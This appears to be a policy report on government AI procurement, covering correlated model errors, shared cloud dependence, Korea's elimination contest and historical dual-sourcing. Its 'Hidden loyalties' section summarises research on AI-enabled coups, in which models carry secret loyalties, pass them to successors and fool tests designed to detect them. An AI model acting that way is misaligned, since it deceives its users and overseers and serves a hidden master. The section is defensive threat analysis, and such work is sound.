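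How much a second model helps depends on how often both fail at once. Suppose each fails on 5% of cases. If the failures are independent, both fail on 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25% of cases. If they are not, the formula needs a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 when the failures are independent and 1 when the two models always fail together. With p as the failure rate of each model:

P(both fail) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

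At a correlation of 0.5, this gives 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6%. Adding the second model then cuts the failure rate by only about half, whereas it would cut the rate to a twentieth if failures were independent. Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples the independent figure, to 0.7%.

Staff can see an outage and switch models, but they may not notice a wrong answer. An agency that asks two models the same question knows to check when they disagree, though it gets no warning if both give the same wrong answer.

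Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if the models had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choices.

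Using models from different companies reduced shared errors surprisingly little. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on Helm, and about 7 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy mattered more than supplier. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues fitted to the Helm data predicts that when two models of average accuracy from different companies are both wrong, they would give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would do so about 74% of the time. A government that buys only the most accurate models is therefore buying the ones most likely to make the same mistakes.

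Mistakes in the answer keys may explain part of this. Large question sets contain some, and when two good models both choose the correct answer to a question with a wrong key, they count as sharing an error. The study also doesn't show how often models fail together in the first place, so it doesn't support using 0.5, or any other particular correlation, in the formula above.

Still, two other studies cited by Kim and colleagues found much the same thing in different ways. Goel and others (2025) used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Wenger and Kenett (2025) found that on creative tasks, language models' responses resemble one another much more than people's do. All of this work predates the models of late 2026, whose errors probably overlap more if the link with accuracy has held.

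Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors would affect hiring, using 20 models' ratings of 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of its applicants. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Agencies that screen job or grant applications could have the same problem, even if each bought its model from a different lab.

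The findings also weaken the case for a low-cost form of redundancy, in which one lab's model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges, the judges overrated models less accurate than themselves. They marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. A second model is still useful as a checker, but an agency that relies on one should also have people check a sample, including cases where the models agree.

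### Shared clouds, chips and middlemen

Different labs' models can run on the same company's cloud. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds among the places customers can get the model, and Anthropic's Claude Gov models run on Amazon's. An agency could buy from both labs and still depend on one cloud company.

As a hypothetical example, suppose each lab's model is down 1% of the time because of the lab's own faults, and each cloud is down 0.5% of the time.

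| Arrangement | Time with no working model | Hours a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| One lab on one cloud | 1.5% | 131 |
| Two labs on one cloud | 0.51% | 45 |
| Three labs on one cloud | 0.50% | 44 |
| Two labs on separate clouds | 0.02% | 2 |

Adding a third lab cuts downtime by about an hour a year, because almost all the remaining downtime comes from the cloud the labs share. Moving one of the two labs to a different cloud cuts it by about 43 hours.

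Middlemen create the same kind of dependence. Michael's remarks about ChatGPT and Grok suggest that Palantir's Maven system now offers models from more than one lab. Its users can switch models if OpenAI's fails, but they lose all of them if Maven goes down. The agency would need a second route to at least one lab, such as a direct contract.

Chips are harder to diversify. A shortage of NVIDIA's chips would affect several labs. Google designs its own chips, but both companies rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their most advanced ones. A disruption in Taiwan would leave labs' existing models running but limit how much extra work any lab could take on, which could matter a great deal if one lab failed and its customers all turned to the others.

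### Hidden loyalties

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to take over a country. Coups have traditionally needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse, and that check would disappear if AI systems replaced those people.

The most important danger for purchasing is a "secret loyalty", where a model appears to serve its users but works for someone else. The authors think a lab's chief executive is the most likely culprit. As AI takes over AI development, a chief executive could order the lab's internal models to build this loyalty into the next generation, with few or no human employees to notice. That generation could pass it on to its successors. The military might eventually buy one of these models, and its tests could miss the loyalty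 because the model would be trying to pass them.

These scenarios assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons design and hacking, and most also assume that armed forces have given such systems a great deal of control. According to the paper, no one could easily have carried out such a scenario in 2025. Researchers had trained "sleeper agent" models that hide their aims, but the deception was basic and easy to detect, and putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing would have been very difficult.

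Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent providers, so that compromised systems from any one provider would not be enough for a coup. The providers must also not depend on the same AI lab. If five drone manufacturers all use one lab's AI to design or pilot their drones, that lab could compromise all five. An official who counts suppliers therefore needs to ask which models each contractor uses.

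Hidden loyalties would also be easier to find if there were several strong labs. The labs could monitor one another's systems, and auditors could use one lab's expertise to examine another's model. If a single lab dominated, it might be the only one with the skills to inspect its own work, and its auditing tools might have the same hidden loyalty. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging the labs into a national project unless that is necessary to reduce other dangers. Forethought accepts that a merger could improve security and reduce racing.

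Buying from more labs also raises the chance that at least one supplier is compromised. If each lab has an independent 2% chance of being compromised, that chance is 2% with one supplier and about 7.8% with four. Spreading purchases therefore makes total control by a plotter much less likely but partial control more likely. Whether this lowers the risk of a coup depends on how many of the armed forces' systems a plotter needs. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. If a quarter of the systems were enough, dividing them equally among four suppliers would give little protection, so what the other three quarters would do matters as much as the split.

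A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos*, considers a more ordinary route, in which plotters pressure or infiltrate whichever institution controls access to the strongest AI. Having several labs would give them more places to try. But if those labs had similar models, getting into one would give the plotters less of an advantage, because the government could use the others to defend itself.

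### Several labs under one official

A government can buy from several labs and still concentrate power if all their AI systems obey the same person. Suppose a head of state demands that every military AI system put presidential orders first, and four labs agree. All four labs' systems will then have the same loyalty. Forethought treats open loyalty to a leader as a separate danger from secret loyalty. Buying from more labs does little to reduce this danger and could even increase it, because an official with four suppliers can more easily drop the one that objects.

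The remedies for this are in the chain of command and the contracts. Forethought recommends that no individual control enough military AI to stage a coup, so large orders would have to go through several officers or need several approvals. Government AI should not serve a party's interests. Contracts should restrict what officials can do with a model and require the lab to guard against tampering and allow audits. Both sides should be able to veto especially dangerous uses.

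This advice is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's position that its models must be available for "all lawful purposes". Forethought also wants AI to follow the law, but points out that some steps towards a coup may be legal, and that a contract or a model's training would have to rule them out separately. By that standard, several suppliers that all accept the same broad terms offer less protection than their number suggests.

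### What each extra model costs

How much testing an agency must do depends on how often labs release new models. Between early September and late November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released at least three notable models. An agency that tested all of them on 50 AI workflows would have run at least 450 tests in about twelve weeks, compared with at least 150 if it used only one lab. Agencies can skip releases, but then they lose some of the benefit of being able to switch to whichever lab is ahead.

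Useful tests also take a lot of work. Hong and colleagues say that evaluating models on real tasks takes more work than most standard benchmarks, and Epoch's staff grade the results by hand. Public rankings that take less work to produce would not have shown the 17-point gap between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. So agencies with the resources to compare models properly have the most to gain from using several.

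Security approval and user training add to the cost of each lab. Almost 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil by early July. If each of them spent two hours learning a second model, that would take about 3.4 million hours, or nearly 1,900 years of full-time work at 1,800 hours a year. A third model would take as long again.

The Pentagon may sometimes do better to spend that effort on the models it already has. An anonymous official told DefenseScoop that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the portal, GenAI.mil, which had no API (the connection that lets other software use a model) and did not let the official build agents or use the models inside an email inbox. Adding another lab to the portal would not fix any of those limits. The estimate is one person's, though, and it compares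 different models as well as different systems.

An agency can reduce these costs by giving each office one main model and choosing different labs for different offices. Most employees would need to learn only one model, and the government would still buy from several labs. But an office whose model failed would have no trained staff or tested workflows for another one. To have a working backup, the office would have to train staff and test workflows on a second model for at least its most important work, and pay for that preparation even in years when nothing went wrong.

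## The case for narrowing contests, standby suppliers and public models

A government has options besides committing permanently to one lab or several. It can fund many firms and drop most of them later, or pay a second lab mainly to stand by. It can also put many labs' models behind one interface, or run a model that no lab can withdraw.

### South Korea's elimination contest

In a narrowing contest, the state funds several firms, tests them at set dates and shifts support from the losers to the survivors. This suits a government that wants a national champion but can't yet tell which firm to choose.

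South Korea began such a contest in June 2025. It aimed for a domestic model that performed at least 95% as well as the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026) in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that fifteen consortia applied and that the government budgeted about $350 million. On 4 August the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and the start-up Upstage.

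The ministry judged the applicants on their technical record, goals, development strategy and likely contribution to the country, as Asia Business Daily's *High Scores for In-House Model Development and Open Source Policies* reported. It also liked their plans to train models from scratch and let other companies use them commercially. The teams received data, and LG, NC AI and Upstage received chips as well. SK Telecom and Naver got no chips at first because the ministry was renting chips from them to supply their rivals. The ministry planned to drop one team every six months until two remained at the end of 2026.

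The first cut, on 15 January 2026, removed two teams instead of one. The ministry gave up to 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for the opinions of ten outside experts and 25 for user tests. LG led with 90.2 points against an average of 79.7, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). The ministry cut NC AI, which came last, and disqualified Naver because it had taken its video and audio encoders (the parts that turn pictures and sound into a form the main model can process) from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's family of models.

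Naver had not retrained those encoders, and the ministry said that a model trained from scratch could not include them. Kan and colleagues say the government had been unclear about what teams could borrow and settled the rule only after the teams had submitted their models. The ministry replied that its guidelines gave examples and that Naver had not asked beforehand, according to Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026). Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed parts were minor, but it sent this explanation during the evaluation, and the ministry didn't count it. The ministry then promised more detailed guidelines for the next round, which suggests that the first set was not precise enough to justify disqualifying a team.

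With only three teams left, the ministry advertised for a fourth. Financial News (2026) reported that Naver Cloud and NC AI were not considering applying, and neither was Kakao, which had failed to make the original five. The ministry chose Motif Technologies, a start-up that had also missed out in August 2025.

### How the best benchmark score lost

On 18 August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif. Motif's model had scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, compared with 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG. Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project* that the ministry itself called this the tenth-best score in the world and the best outside the United States and China. Motif had fewer than 30 employees and had used about $15 million of computing power to develop the model, by Kan and colleagues' estimate.

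The scoring formula explains much of the result. The index counted for only 25 of the 100 points, so Motif's 16-point lead over LG shrank to about 4. The best and worst teams were also 4 points apart across the whole benchmark category. The gap was 2.4 points in the expert reviews and 5 in the user tests, and Motif came last in both.

Motif finished last because of the user tests. Without them, it would have been at least 1.6 points ahead of the team with the worst benchmark results, since it had a 4-point benchmark lead over that team and lost 2.4 points with the experts.

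서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* that the testers were 49 heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public. Kan and colleagues say none of the testing was blind, so testers may have favoured LG and SK Telecom because they knew the names. Kan and colleagues also found the expert criteria, such as "ecosystem impact", opaque and likely to favour large companies.

The ministry had a reasonable case for its weighting. It wanted models that people would use, benchmarks can mislead, and the teams had agreed to the criteria in advance. But it could have hidden the names of the models with almost no effort.

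Motif objected to its elimination and asked for detailed scores and an explanation, but not for reinstatement (Lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The government dismissed the objection on 10 September. According to *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명* (김, 2026), the notice gave no specific reasons, though the ministry promised to explain separately.

### A prize that lost its value

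By then the government had begun to doubt the contest. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon asked whether a system designed a year and a half earlier was still valid when AI changed every three to six months. His deputy, Ryu Je-myung, traced the rethink to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April and convinced the firms and experts he consulted that the contest was too small, according to 이 (2026), in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진*. The lawmaker Han Dong-hoon criticized this explanation, writing that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began and that Korea had lacked a strategy.

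In October the ministry settled on two programmes. The contest will continue, and the ministry expects to choose two winners from LG, SK Telecom and Upstage in February 2027. A separate frontier programme is due to start in March with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of government investment, about ten times the contest's budget. Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*, reports that 3.9 trillion won of this is for 10,000 NVIDIA Vera Rubin chips and the rest is for training data, and that companies must match the government's investment with private funds.

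*Korea bets W4.7tr on frontier AI* (Jie, 2026) explains that the frontier programme will be open to firms that were never in the contest, so the contest's winners will have to compete with them for this money. In October the ministry had not decided whether to give the finalists any advantage. Opening the programme to other firms is probably right, since the contest had just dropped the team with the highest benchmark score. But it also means firms spent up to eighteen months competing for a position that may be worth much less than they expected.

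Bae says the two programmes serve different needs, because a factory may want a cheap, specialised model more than the most capable one. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the distinction will last. If the frontier programme succeeds, he says, companies and public bodies will probably use its model instead (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

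Losing a contest can also make a good firm look incapable, as an industry official told Nam. But after Naver lost, a consortium led by Naver Cloud still won a government project in September to build a cybersecurity model, with up to 256 NVIDIA chips, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

Germany's contest avoids some of these problems by funding different methods instead of near-copies of the leading models. In July 2026 the country's innovation agency, SPRIND (2026), chose ten European teams for a contest worth €125 million. Each team gets up to €3 million in the first stage. Up to six then get another €8 million each, and up to three of those get a final €15.5 million each.

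If every place is filled, the three finalists will receive €79.5 million and the seven other teams €45 million, so about 36% of the money will go to teams that don't win. Paying that much to postpone the choice looks reasonable when nobody knows which method will work. But the contest lasts until autumn 2028, and the jury could find, as Korea did, that the frontier has advanced in the meantime.

### A second supplier kept ready

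An agency that needs AI now can give one lab most of the work and pay another to be ready to take over. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how likely the agency is to lose its main supplier.

Suppose that losing the main supplier would cost an agency $1 million a day, and that finding and preparing a replacement from scratch would take 180 days. The loss would be $180 million. If a standby costs $10 million a year and could take over at once, it pays for itself when the yearly chance of loss is above:

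10 / 180 = 5.6%

The 180-day figure is realistic. The Pentagon was still finishing its move off Claude in September 2026, about six months after the government turned against Anthropic.

The yearly chance is much harder to estimate. This happened once in about five years of supply, adding together the time each of the four labs with Pentagon awards had supplied it and counting Anthropic only until the ban. That implies a rate of about 20% a year, but a single event can't establish a rate. If the true rate were a quarter of that, the standby would cost slightly more than it saved. The government also caused this loss, so besides insuring against such losses, it can make them less likely by settling disputes with its suppliers.

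The calculation assumes that the standby works on the day the agency needs it, but a standby that nobody uses gradually becomes unready. Labs retire old models, and instructions written for one version may not work well with the next. The agency changes its databases without updating the standby's connections to them. Security approvals lapse, trained staff leave, and the standby lab moves its engineers to customers who are buying more. If other customers lose the same main supplier, they may all turn to the standby lab at once, and it may not have enough chips to serve them.

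If q is the chance that the standby works when needed, the break-even point becomes:

p = annual cost / (loss avoided × q)

With q at 50%, the $10 million standby pays for itself only if the yearly chance of losing the main supplier is above 11.1%. If the agency spends another $2 million a year on drills that raise q to 90%, the total cost rises to $12 million, but the break-even chance falls to 7.4%.

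The best way to practice switching to a standby supplier is probably to use it for ordinary work. An agency could send it a tenth of its real requests all year, and turn off the main model for a day every few months to see what breaks. It would then learn of problems from complaints about routine tasks rather than during a crisis.

HHS's planned sole-source award to Anthropic suggests that having a second supplier does not guarantee a standby. The department had also given its staff ChatGPT, but apparently never prepared it to take over the work built around Claude.

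### Many models on one platform

A government can reduce the work of switching by building a single platform and connecting many labs' models to it. GSA's version for civilian agencies is USAi, which it launched in 2025. (GenAI.mil does a similar job for the military.)

Before building USAi, GSA tested an early chatbot and found that employees wanted a chat tool, a way to connect models to their own software, and a way for managers to see how people were using AI. USAi provides all three. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi after launching it as a free service* (2026) lists models on the platform from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Once an agency has connected its software to USAi, it can try another lab's model without building a new connection, although it still has to test whether the new model does the job well.

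Fifteen agencies used USAi in April 2026 and more than 25 in June, when GSA planned to add another 60 by the end of the year, according to MeriTalk. It was free for those early users. On 1 September GSA changed its website to say that agencies must pay a platform fee plus whatever their use of the models costs. FedScoop asked for details of the new prices but received none before it published. GSA's budget request in April had already said that the platform would have to recover its costs in fiscal 2027.

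Charging agencies to use the platform, instead of offering it free, would give them more reason to choose cheaper models for simple tasks and make the platform less dependent on GSA finding the money every year. But a fee may discourage agencies from experimenting, and a flat fee would be hardest on small agencies, which are least able to build their own platform.

USAi also has to compete with GSA's own discounts. In late November, GSA's *Buy SI* ("super intelligence") offered Google's Gemini to any federal agency for 47 cents until February 2027. An agency that looks only at this year's budget could pay less to depend on one lab than to keep a choice of several.

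Like Palantir's Maven, USAi is a single point of failure for agencies with no other access to a lab. GSA can also remove a lab for everyone, as it did with Anthropic during the ban, so having seven companies to choose from doesn't protect an agency from a decision made above GSA.

### Models the state runs itself

A model running on the government's own computers can keep working after a dispute with its maker. The government can get one by downloading open weights, which a developer has published for others to run, or by paying for a public model.

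Kan and colleagues argue that only a model a country trains itself and runs on its own chips fully removes dependence. Switzerland has come close with Apertus, which two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained it on the centre's Alps supercomputer and published the training data and methods as well as the weights, so that an outsider can check how they made it. (The dangers of publishing weights are a separate question from their value to a buyer.)

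The main weakness is quality. The best open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese and trail the leading closed models by some months. Other countries are further back. In August, Motif's model was the best from outside the United States and China, and the three teams still in Korea's contest were 10 to 16 points behind it. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of 10 points or more on that index has almost always meant a large jump in ability. Even Korea's new $3.5 billion programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models.

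Apertus trails by much more. Its first version, with up to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), performed about as well as the open Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024. An agency still using that version in December 2026 would be about two years behind other open models and further behind closed ones.

If Motif's $15 million is a guide, catching up costs less than it may seem, but that figure covers only the computing for one model, which others will soon overtake. A state that wants to stay only a few months behind the frontier has to keep paying for new models and for the staff and chips to run them.

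Downloading someone else's model avoids most of that expense but leaves the state dependent on the developer for the next version. Licences are also getting stricter. The Chinese lab Moonshot requires businesses that earn more than $20 million a year from hosting models to negotiate a separate agreement before offering its Kimi K3 model. That rule might apply to a large contractor hosting the model for an agency, though perhaps not to an agency running the model for itself.

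A state-run model can still be a good standby even if it is a poor main supplier. In the earlier example, suppose it costs the same $10 million a year and can do 70% of the lost work. It would save $126 million of the $180 million and pay for itself if the yearly chance of losing the main lab were above 7.9%. If it could do only 30% of the work, the break-even point would be 18.5%. An agency can estimate this share by testing the model on a sample of its own tasks before buying the chips.

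## What past single and split awards cost and delivered

Governments had to choose between one supplier and several long before they bought AI. The US military has divided orders for missiles and jet engines between rival firms, and NASA paid two companies to build spacecraft for the same job. The Pentagon tried to buy cloud computing from one company before it settled on four.

### Why a second supplier can cost more

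A company with the only contract can raise its price once the buyer depends on it. A rival limits this, because the buyer can move orders to whichever firm offers better terms. But the second firm's factory, tools and testing cost money, and each firm makes fewer units. Smaller production runs are more expensive per unit because manufacturers' unit costs fall with practice. If every doubling of output cuts the cost of a missile by 10%, a firm that makes half as many will finish with a unit cost about 11% higher. Splitting the award saves the buyer money only if competition lowers prices by more than these extra costs raise them.

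In *Second Sourcing*, Riordan and Sappington (1989) modelled multi-stage defence procurement and concluded that a second source is often of limited value and in many cases leaves society worse off than a single supplier would. This can happen when a firm expects to share the production work, because it then has less to gain from a good design and spends less on development.

Splitting an award can also change how firms bid. Anton and Yao (1989), in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation*, studied auctions in which the buyer can give the whole job to one firm or divide it between two, and each firm knows the other's costs. Suppose each firm quotes one price for the whole job and another for half, and the buyer takes the cheapest combination. Their costs are:

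| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Whole job | $100 million | $110 million |
| Half the job | $45 million | $50 million |

Each firm can do half the job for less than half the cost of the whole, perhaps because doing all of it would require overtime and extra equipment. If the agency insists on a single winner, firm A can win by bidding just under firm B's cost, and the agency pays about $110 million.

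Now suppose the agency allows a split and divides the work when prices tie. Both firms quote $115 million for the whole job. For half, A quotes $60 million and B quotes $55 million, which also adds up to $115 million, so the agency splits the work. A makes a profit of $15 million on its half. The whole job would cost A $100 million, and A would have to bid just under $115 million to win it, leaving a profit of slightly less than $15 million. B makes $5 million on its half and would also make slightly less on the whole job, so neither firm has a reason to bid lower.

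The split is efficient, since the work costs the two firms $95 million instead of the $100 million it would cost A alone. Yet the agency pays $5 million more than it would with a single winner. The firms don't have to meet in secret to get this result. In *Coordination in split award auctions* (Anton and Yao, 1992), the same economists pointed out that either firm can veto a split by quoting a very high price for its half, so a split happens only if both find it worthwhile. (The example uses the highest price that the two firms could sustain. Lower ones are possible.)

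Firms usually don't know each other's costs exactly. Anton, Brusco and Lopomo (2009), in *Split-Award Procurement Auctions with Uncertain Scale Economies*, found that when costs are private, allowing a split lowers the price if the work is split but raises it if one firm wins everything. The buyer gains overall if a split is likely enough. They also examined the bids in one American defence procurement and found patterns consistent with "bid-to-lose", in which a firm quotes a high price for the whole job and aims to win a profitable share of it instead.

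A buyer may still accept a higher price now to keep a competitor for later. A firm that wins none of this year's order may leave the business, while winning part of it would let the firm keep the staff and equipment to bid next year. *Dual Sourcing in Repeated Procurement Competitions* (Klotz and Chatterjee, 1995) modelled two rounds of buying in which firms pay to enter and then learn as they produce. In some cases, splitting the work lowered the expected total cost. Anton and Yao likewise thought that the effect on firms' investment might justify a split that looks collusive.

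### Missiles

The most favourable evidence for splitting comes from old studies of weapons programmes. Gansler, Lucyshyn and Vorhis (2011), in *Impact of Continuous Competition on Operations and Support Costs*, list thirteen of them from 1964 to 1979, with net savings of 12% to 52%. They wanted the Pentagon to split more awards, and argued that a sole supplier has so little reason to improve that it never achieves the savings expected from large volumes.

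Those percentages probably overstate what the policy saved. Analysts have to estimate what the original supplier would have charged without a rival, and a high estimate produces a large saving. The sample was also skewed, because in most of the programmes the Pentagon had brought in a second firm when it was unhappy with the first one's quality, and a supplier that is doing unusually badly has plenty of room to improve. A Virginia Tech thesis, *A savings study on dual sourcing in the Defense Department* (1990), examined prices in four missile programmes and found that the government had lost money on all four.

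Lyon (2006), in *Does Dual Sourcing Lower Procurement Costs?*, dealt with the selection problem more carefully, using data that followed tactical missile programmes over time. The Pentagon had added second suppliers more often after quality problems and where the firms would have found it hard to collude without an explicit agreement, but not in response to poor cost control. After correcting statistically for these choices, Lyon still found that dual sourcing significantly reduced the government's costs.

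So the saving seems to be real, at least for missiles, but it didn't apply to all of them and took years to appear. *Competition and Technological Complexity in Procurement* (Lyon, 2000), an earlier version of the research, found no savings on simple missiles, although Pentagon policy had particularly encouraged competition for those. Complex missiles became cheaper only by the seventh year of dual sourcing. Seven years is a long wait in AI, where Anthropic was founded only in 2021.

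### Fighter engines

By the late 1970s, the Air Force depended on Pratt & Whitney for the engines of its F-15 and F-16 fighters and was frustrated by the engines' reliability. It paid General Electric (GE) to adapt an engine originally developed for the B-1 bomber. In 1984 it gave GE about three-quarters of the first competitive order and Pratt the rest, and it could change the shares each year. By the Air Force's own figures, the first four years of competition cut purchase costs to about 30% below its earlier estimates and lifetime costs to about 21% below.

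Running and maintaining a major weapon accounts for 65% to 70% of its lifetime cost, according to Gansler and colleagues, who therefore regard engines as an excellent candidate for competition. The Air Force also paid for integration. Later F-16s had an engine bay that could take either company's engine, although a squadron normally flew with only one type.

The Pentagon planned a similar contest for the F-35, with GE and Rolls-Royce developing an alternative to Pratt's engine. This time the second engine needed its own expensive development programme. In 2007 federal auditors estimated that competition would have to save about 10% to 12% to recover the extra investment. The F-16's 21% saving is limited evidence that this was achievable, because the Air Force had calculated it against its own forecasts and GE's earlier engine had started from an existing design.

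The Pentagon cancelled the second F-35 engine in 2011, after spending about $3 billion and with an estimated $2.9 billion still to spend. Congress had kept the project alive for years against the Pentagon's wishes. Gansler and colleagues list the engine among the military's missed opportunities. Whether or not they are right, stopping halfway was the worst available outcome, because taxpayers paid for roughly half of a second supplier and never got a competition in production.

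### NASA's two spacecraft

In September 2014 NASA chose two companies to take astronauts to the International Space Station under its Commercial Crew programme. The fixed-price contracts were worth up to $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. NASA's inspector general estimated in 2019 that a seat would cost about $90 million with Boeing and $55 million with SpaceX.

SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020. Boeing's Starliner did so in June 2024, but several thrusters failed as it approached the station, and NASA brought the capsule back empty. Its two astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March. In November 2025 NASA reduced its firm order from Boeing from six flights to four and decided the next one would carry only cargo.

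NASA could not have known in 2014 that hiring only SpaceX would have been the better choice. Its selection official rated Boeing's proposal the strongest on everything except price, so a single award could easily have gone to Boeing. American astronauts would then have depended on Russian rockets for at least four more years.

The programme is therefore good evidence for hiring two firms when a buyer can't predict which one will deliver. It is weaker evidence that competition lowers prices, because NASA fixed both prices at the start and the more expensive firm had the longer delays. The fixed price protected NASA from Boeing's overruns, which have cost the company more than $2 billion, but a fixed-price contract with one firm would have done that too.

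### The Pentagon's single cloud contract

The closest precedent for AI is probably the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure, or JEDI, a contract to store the Pentagon's data and run its software in a commercial company's data centres. The Pentagon invited bids in July 2018, with a ceiling of $10 billion over ten years. It planned to choose only one winner, although most companies it consulted had recommended several.

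Oracle challenged the single award before GAO, which also rules on disputes over federal contracts. GAO's *Oracle America, Inc* (2018) sets out the Pentagon's reasons. The contracting officer believed that one supplier would offer better terms, that managing several contracts would cost more than it was worth, and that multiple clouds would increase security risks and make data harder to use. An official from the Pentagon's digital service testified that bringing in a single vendor was already "a big lift" and said of bringing in several at once, "I just don't think we have the technical expertise to do that well."

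GAO accepted this reasoning and rejected Oracle's protest. But a single contract of that size gave every losing company a reason to keep fighting and attracted political attention. In July 2019, when Amazon and Microsoft were the only finalists, President Trump, a critic of Amazon, promised to "take a very long look" at the deal (Superville and O'Brien, 2019, *Lawmakers to Trump*). Members of Congress lobbied on both sides.

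Microsoft won later that year and Amazon sued. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021, two months after a court refused to dismiss Amazon's case, according to PilieroMazza's *DOD Cancels $10 Billion JEDI Contract, Takes New Direction on Cloud Procurement*. In *Future of the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure Cloud Contract*, the Department of Defense said that its needs had changed and that both the technology and its own knowledge of cloud computing had matured. The lawsuit and these changes could both have contributed to the cancellation. If the department had learned to manage several clouds, then its 2018 argument for a single supplier was sound when it was made but no longer applied.

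Its replacement, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), went to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle in December 2022, with a shared ceiling of $9 billion (Copp and O'Brien, 2022, *Pentagon cloud contract to be shared by Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle*). That was almost four and a half years after the Pentagon first invited bids for JEDI. Part of the delay came from a president's unusual hostility to one bidder, so awarding a contract to one company would not always go so badly. But a company that has lost the bidding for a ten-year monopoly has much more reason to sue than one that can compete for the next order.

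### How the four cloud companies shared the work

JWCC guaranteed each company only $100,000, according to Fierce Network's *Pentagon's JWCC task orders top half a billion dollars*. Everything else depended on later orders, for which the four were normally supposed to compete. The Pentagon declined to tell Fierce Network how it had divided them. Sweetspot's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability*, a page from a commercial contract database, gives these totals as of about June 2026:

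| Company | Money obligated | Share | Orders |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amazon | $390.2 million | 52% | 77 |
| Microsoft | $237.0 million | 32% | 79 |
| Oracle | $95.2 million | 13% | 20 |
| Google | $21.6 million | 3% | 14 |

When the Pentagon announced the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) in 2021, it thought only Amazon and Microsoft could meet its requirements. It later admitted two more companies, but Amazon and Microsoft still got 84% of the money. The effective number of suppliers is therefore about 2.5, although four companies hold contracts. Federal Compass' *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC)*, another database, gives a slightly lower total for Amazon than the one used here, at $370.3 million.

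Several of the largest orders were uncontested, so the uneven division is not just the result of two companies repeatedly beating the others. In November 2024 the Army gave Amazon an order whose potential value later reached $886 million, and HigherGov's *HC105023D0005-W519TC25FA004* lists one bid. That potential value is more than the Pentagon had obligated to all four companies by June 2026. The Army had described what it wanted as Amazon cloud services, so the lack of other bids is unsurprising. OrangeSlices AI's *AWS awarded $398M Missile Defense Agency (MDA) Cloud Environment Off-Premise Segment 2* (2026) reports that Amazon also won a $398 million Missile Defense Agency order as the only bidder.

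In 2025 the Naval Sea Systems Command, which buys and maintains the Navy's ships, arranged sole-source cloud orders for Microsoft and Amazon, so the two suppliers did not compete for the work. Microsoft's order was worth $65 million and Amazon's $76 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon, Microsoft Cloud Services Orders Withstand G2’s Protests* (2026).

The command had asked Amazon, Google and Oracle whether they could take over the systems running on Microsoft's cloud. All three replied that they could not fully support the existing setup, or could not do so in time, according to Washington Technology's *Navy awards Microsoft sole-source cloud contract, admits vendor lock-in risk* (2025). For the systems going to Amazon, GAO's *G2 Ops, Inc* (2026) records officials' estimate that using another provider would cost $75 million and take at least 36 months. The order itself was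 worth about the same amount, so switching would not have saved the Navy money even if a rival had done the work for free.

G2 Ops, the small company that had been supporting the command's old cloud, protested. GAO refused to consider whether the Navy should have held a competition, because only companies with a JWCC contract may raise that complaint. So a multi-vendor contract can prevent lawsuits like those that ended JEDI, partly because fewer companies are able to sue. That makes buying faster, but fewer outsiders can challenge an order placed without competition.

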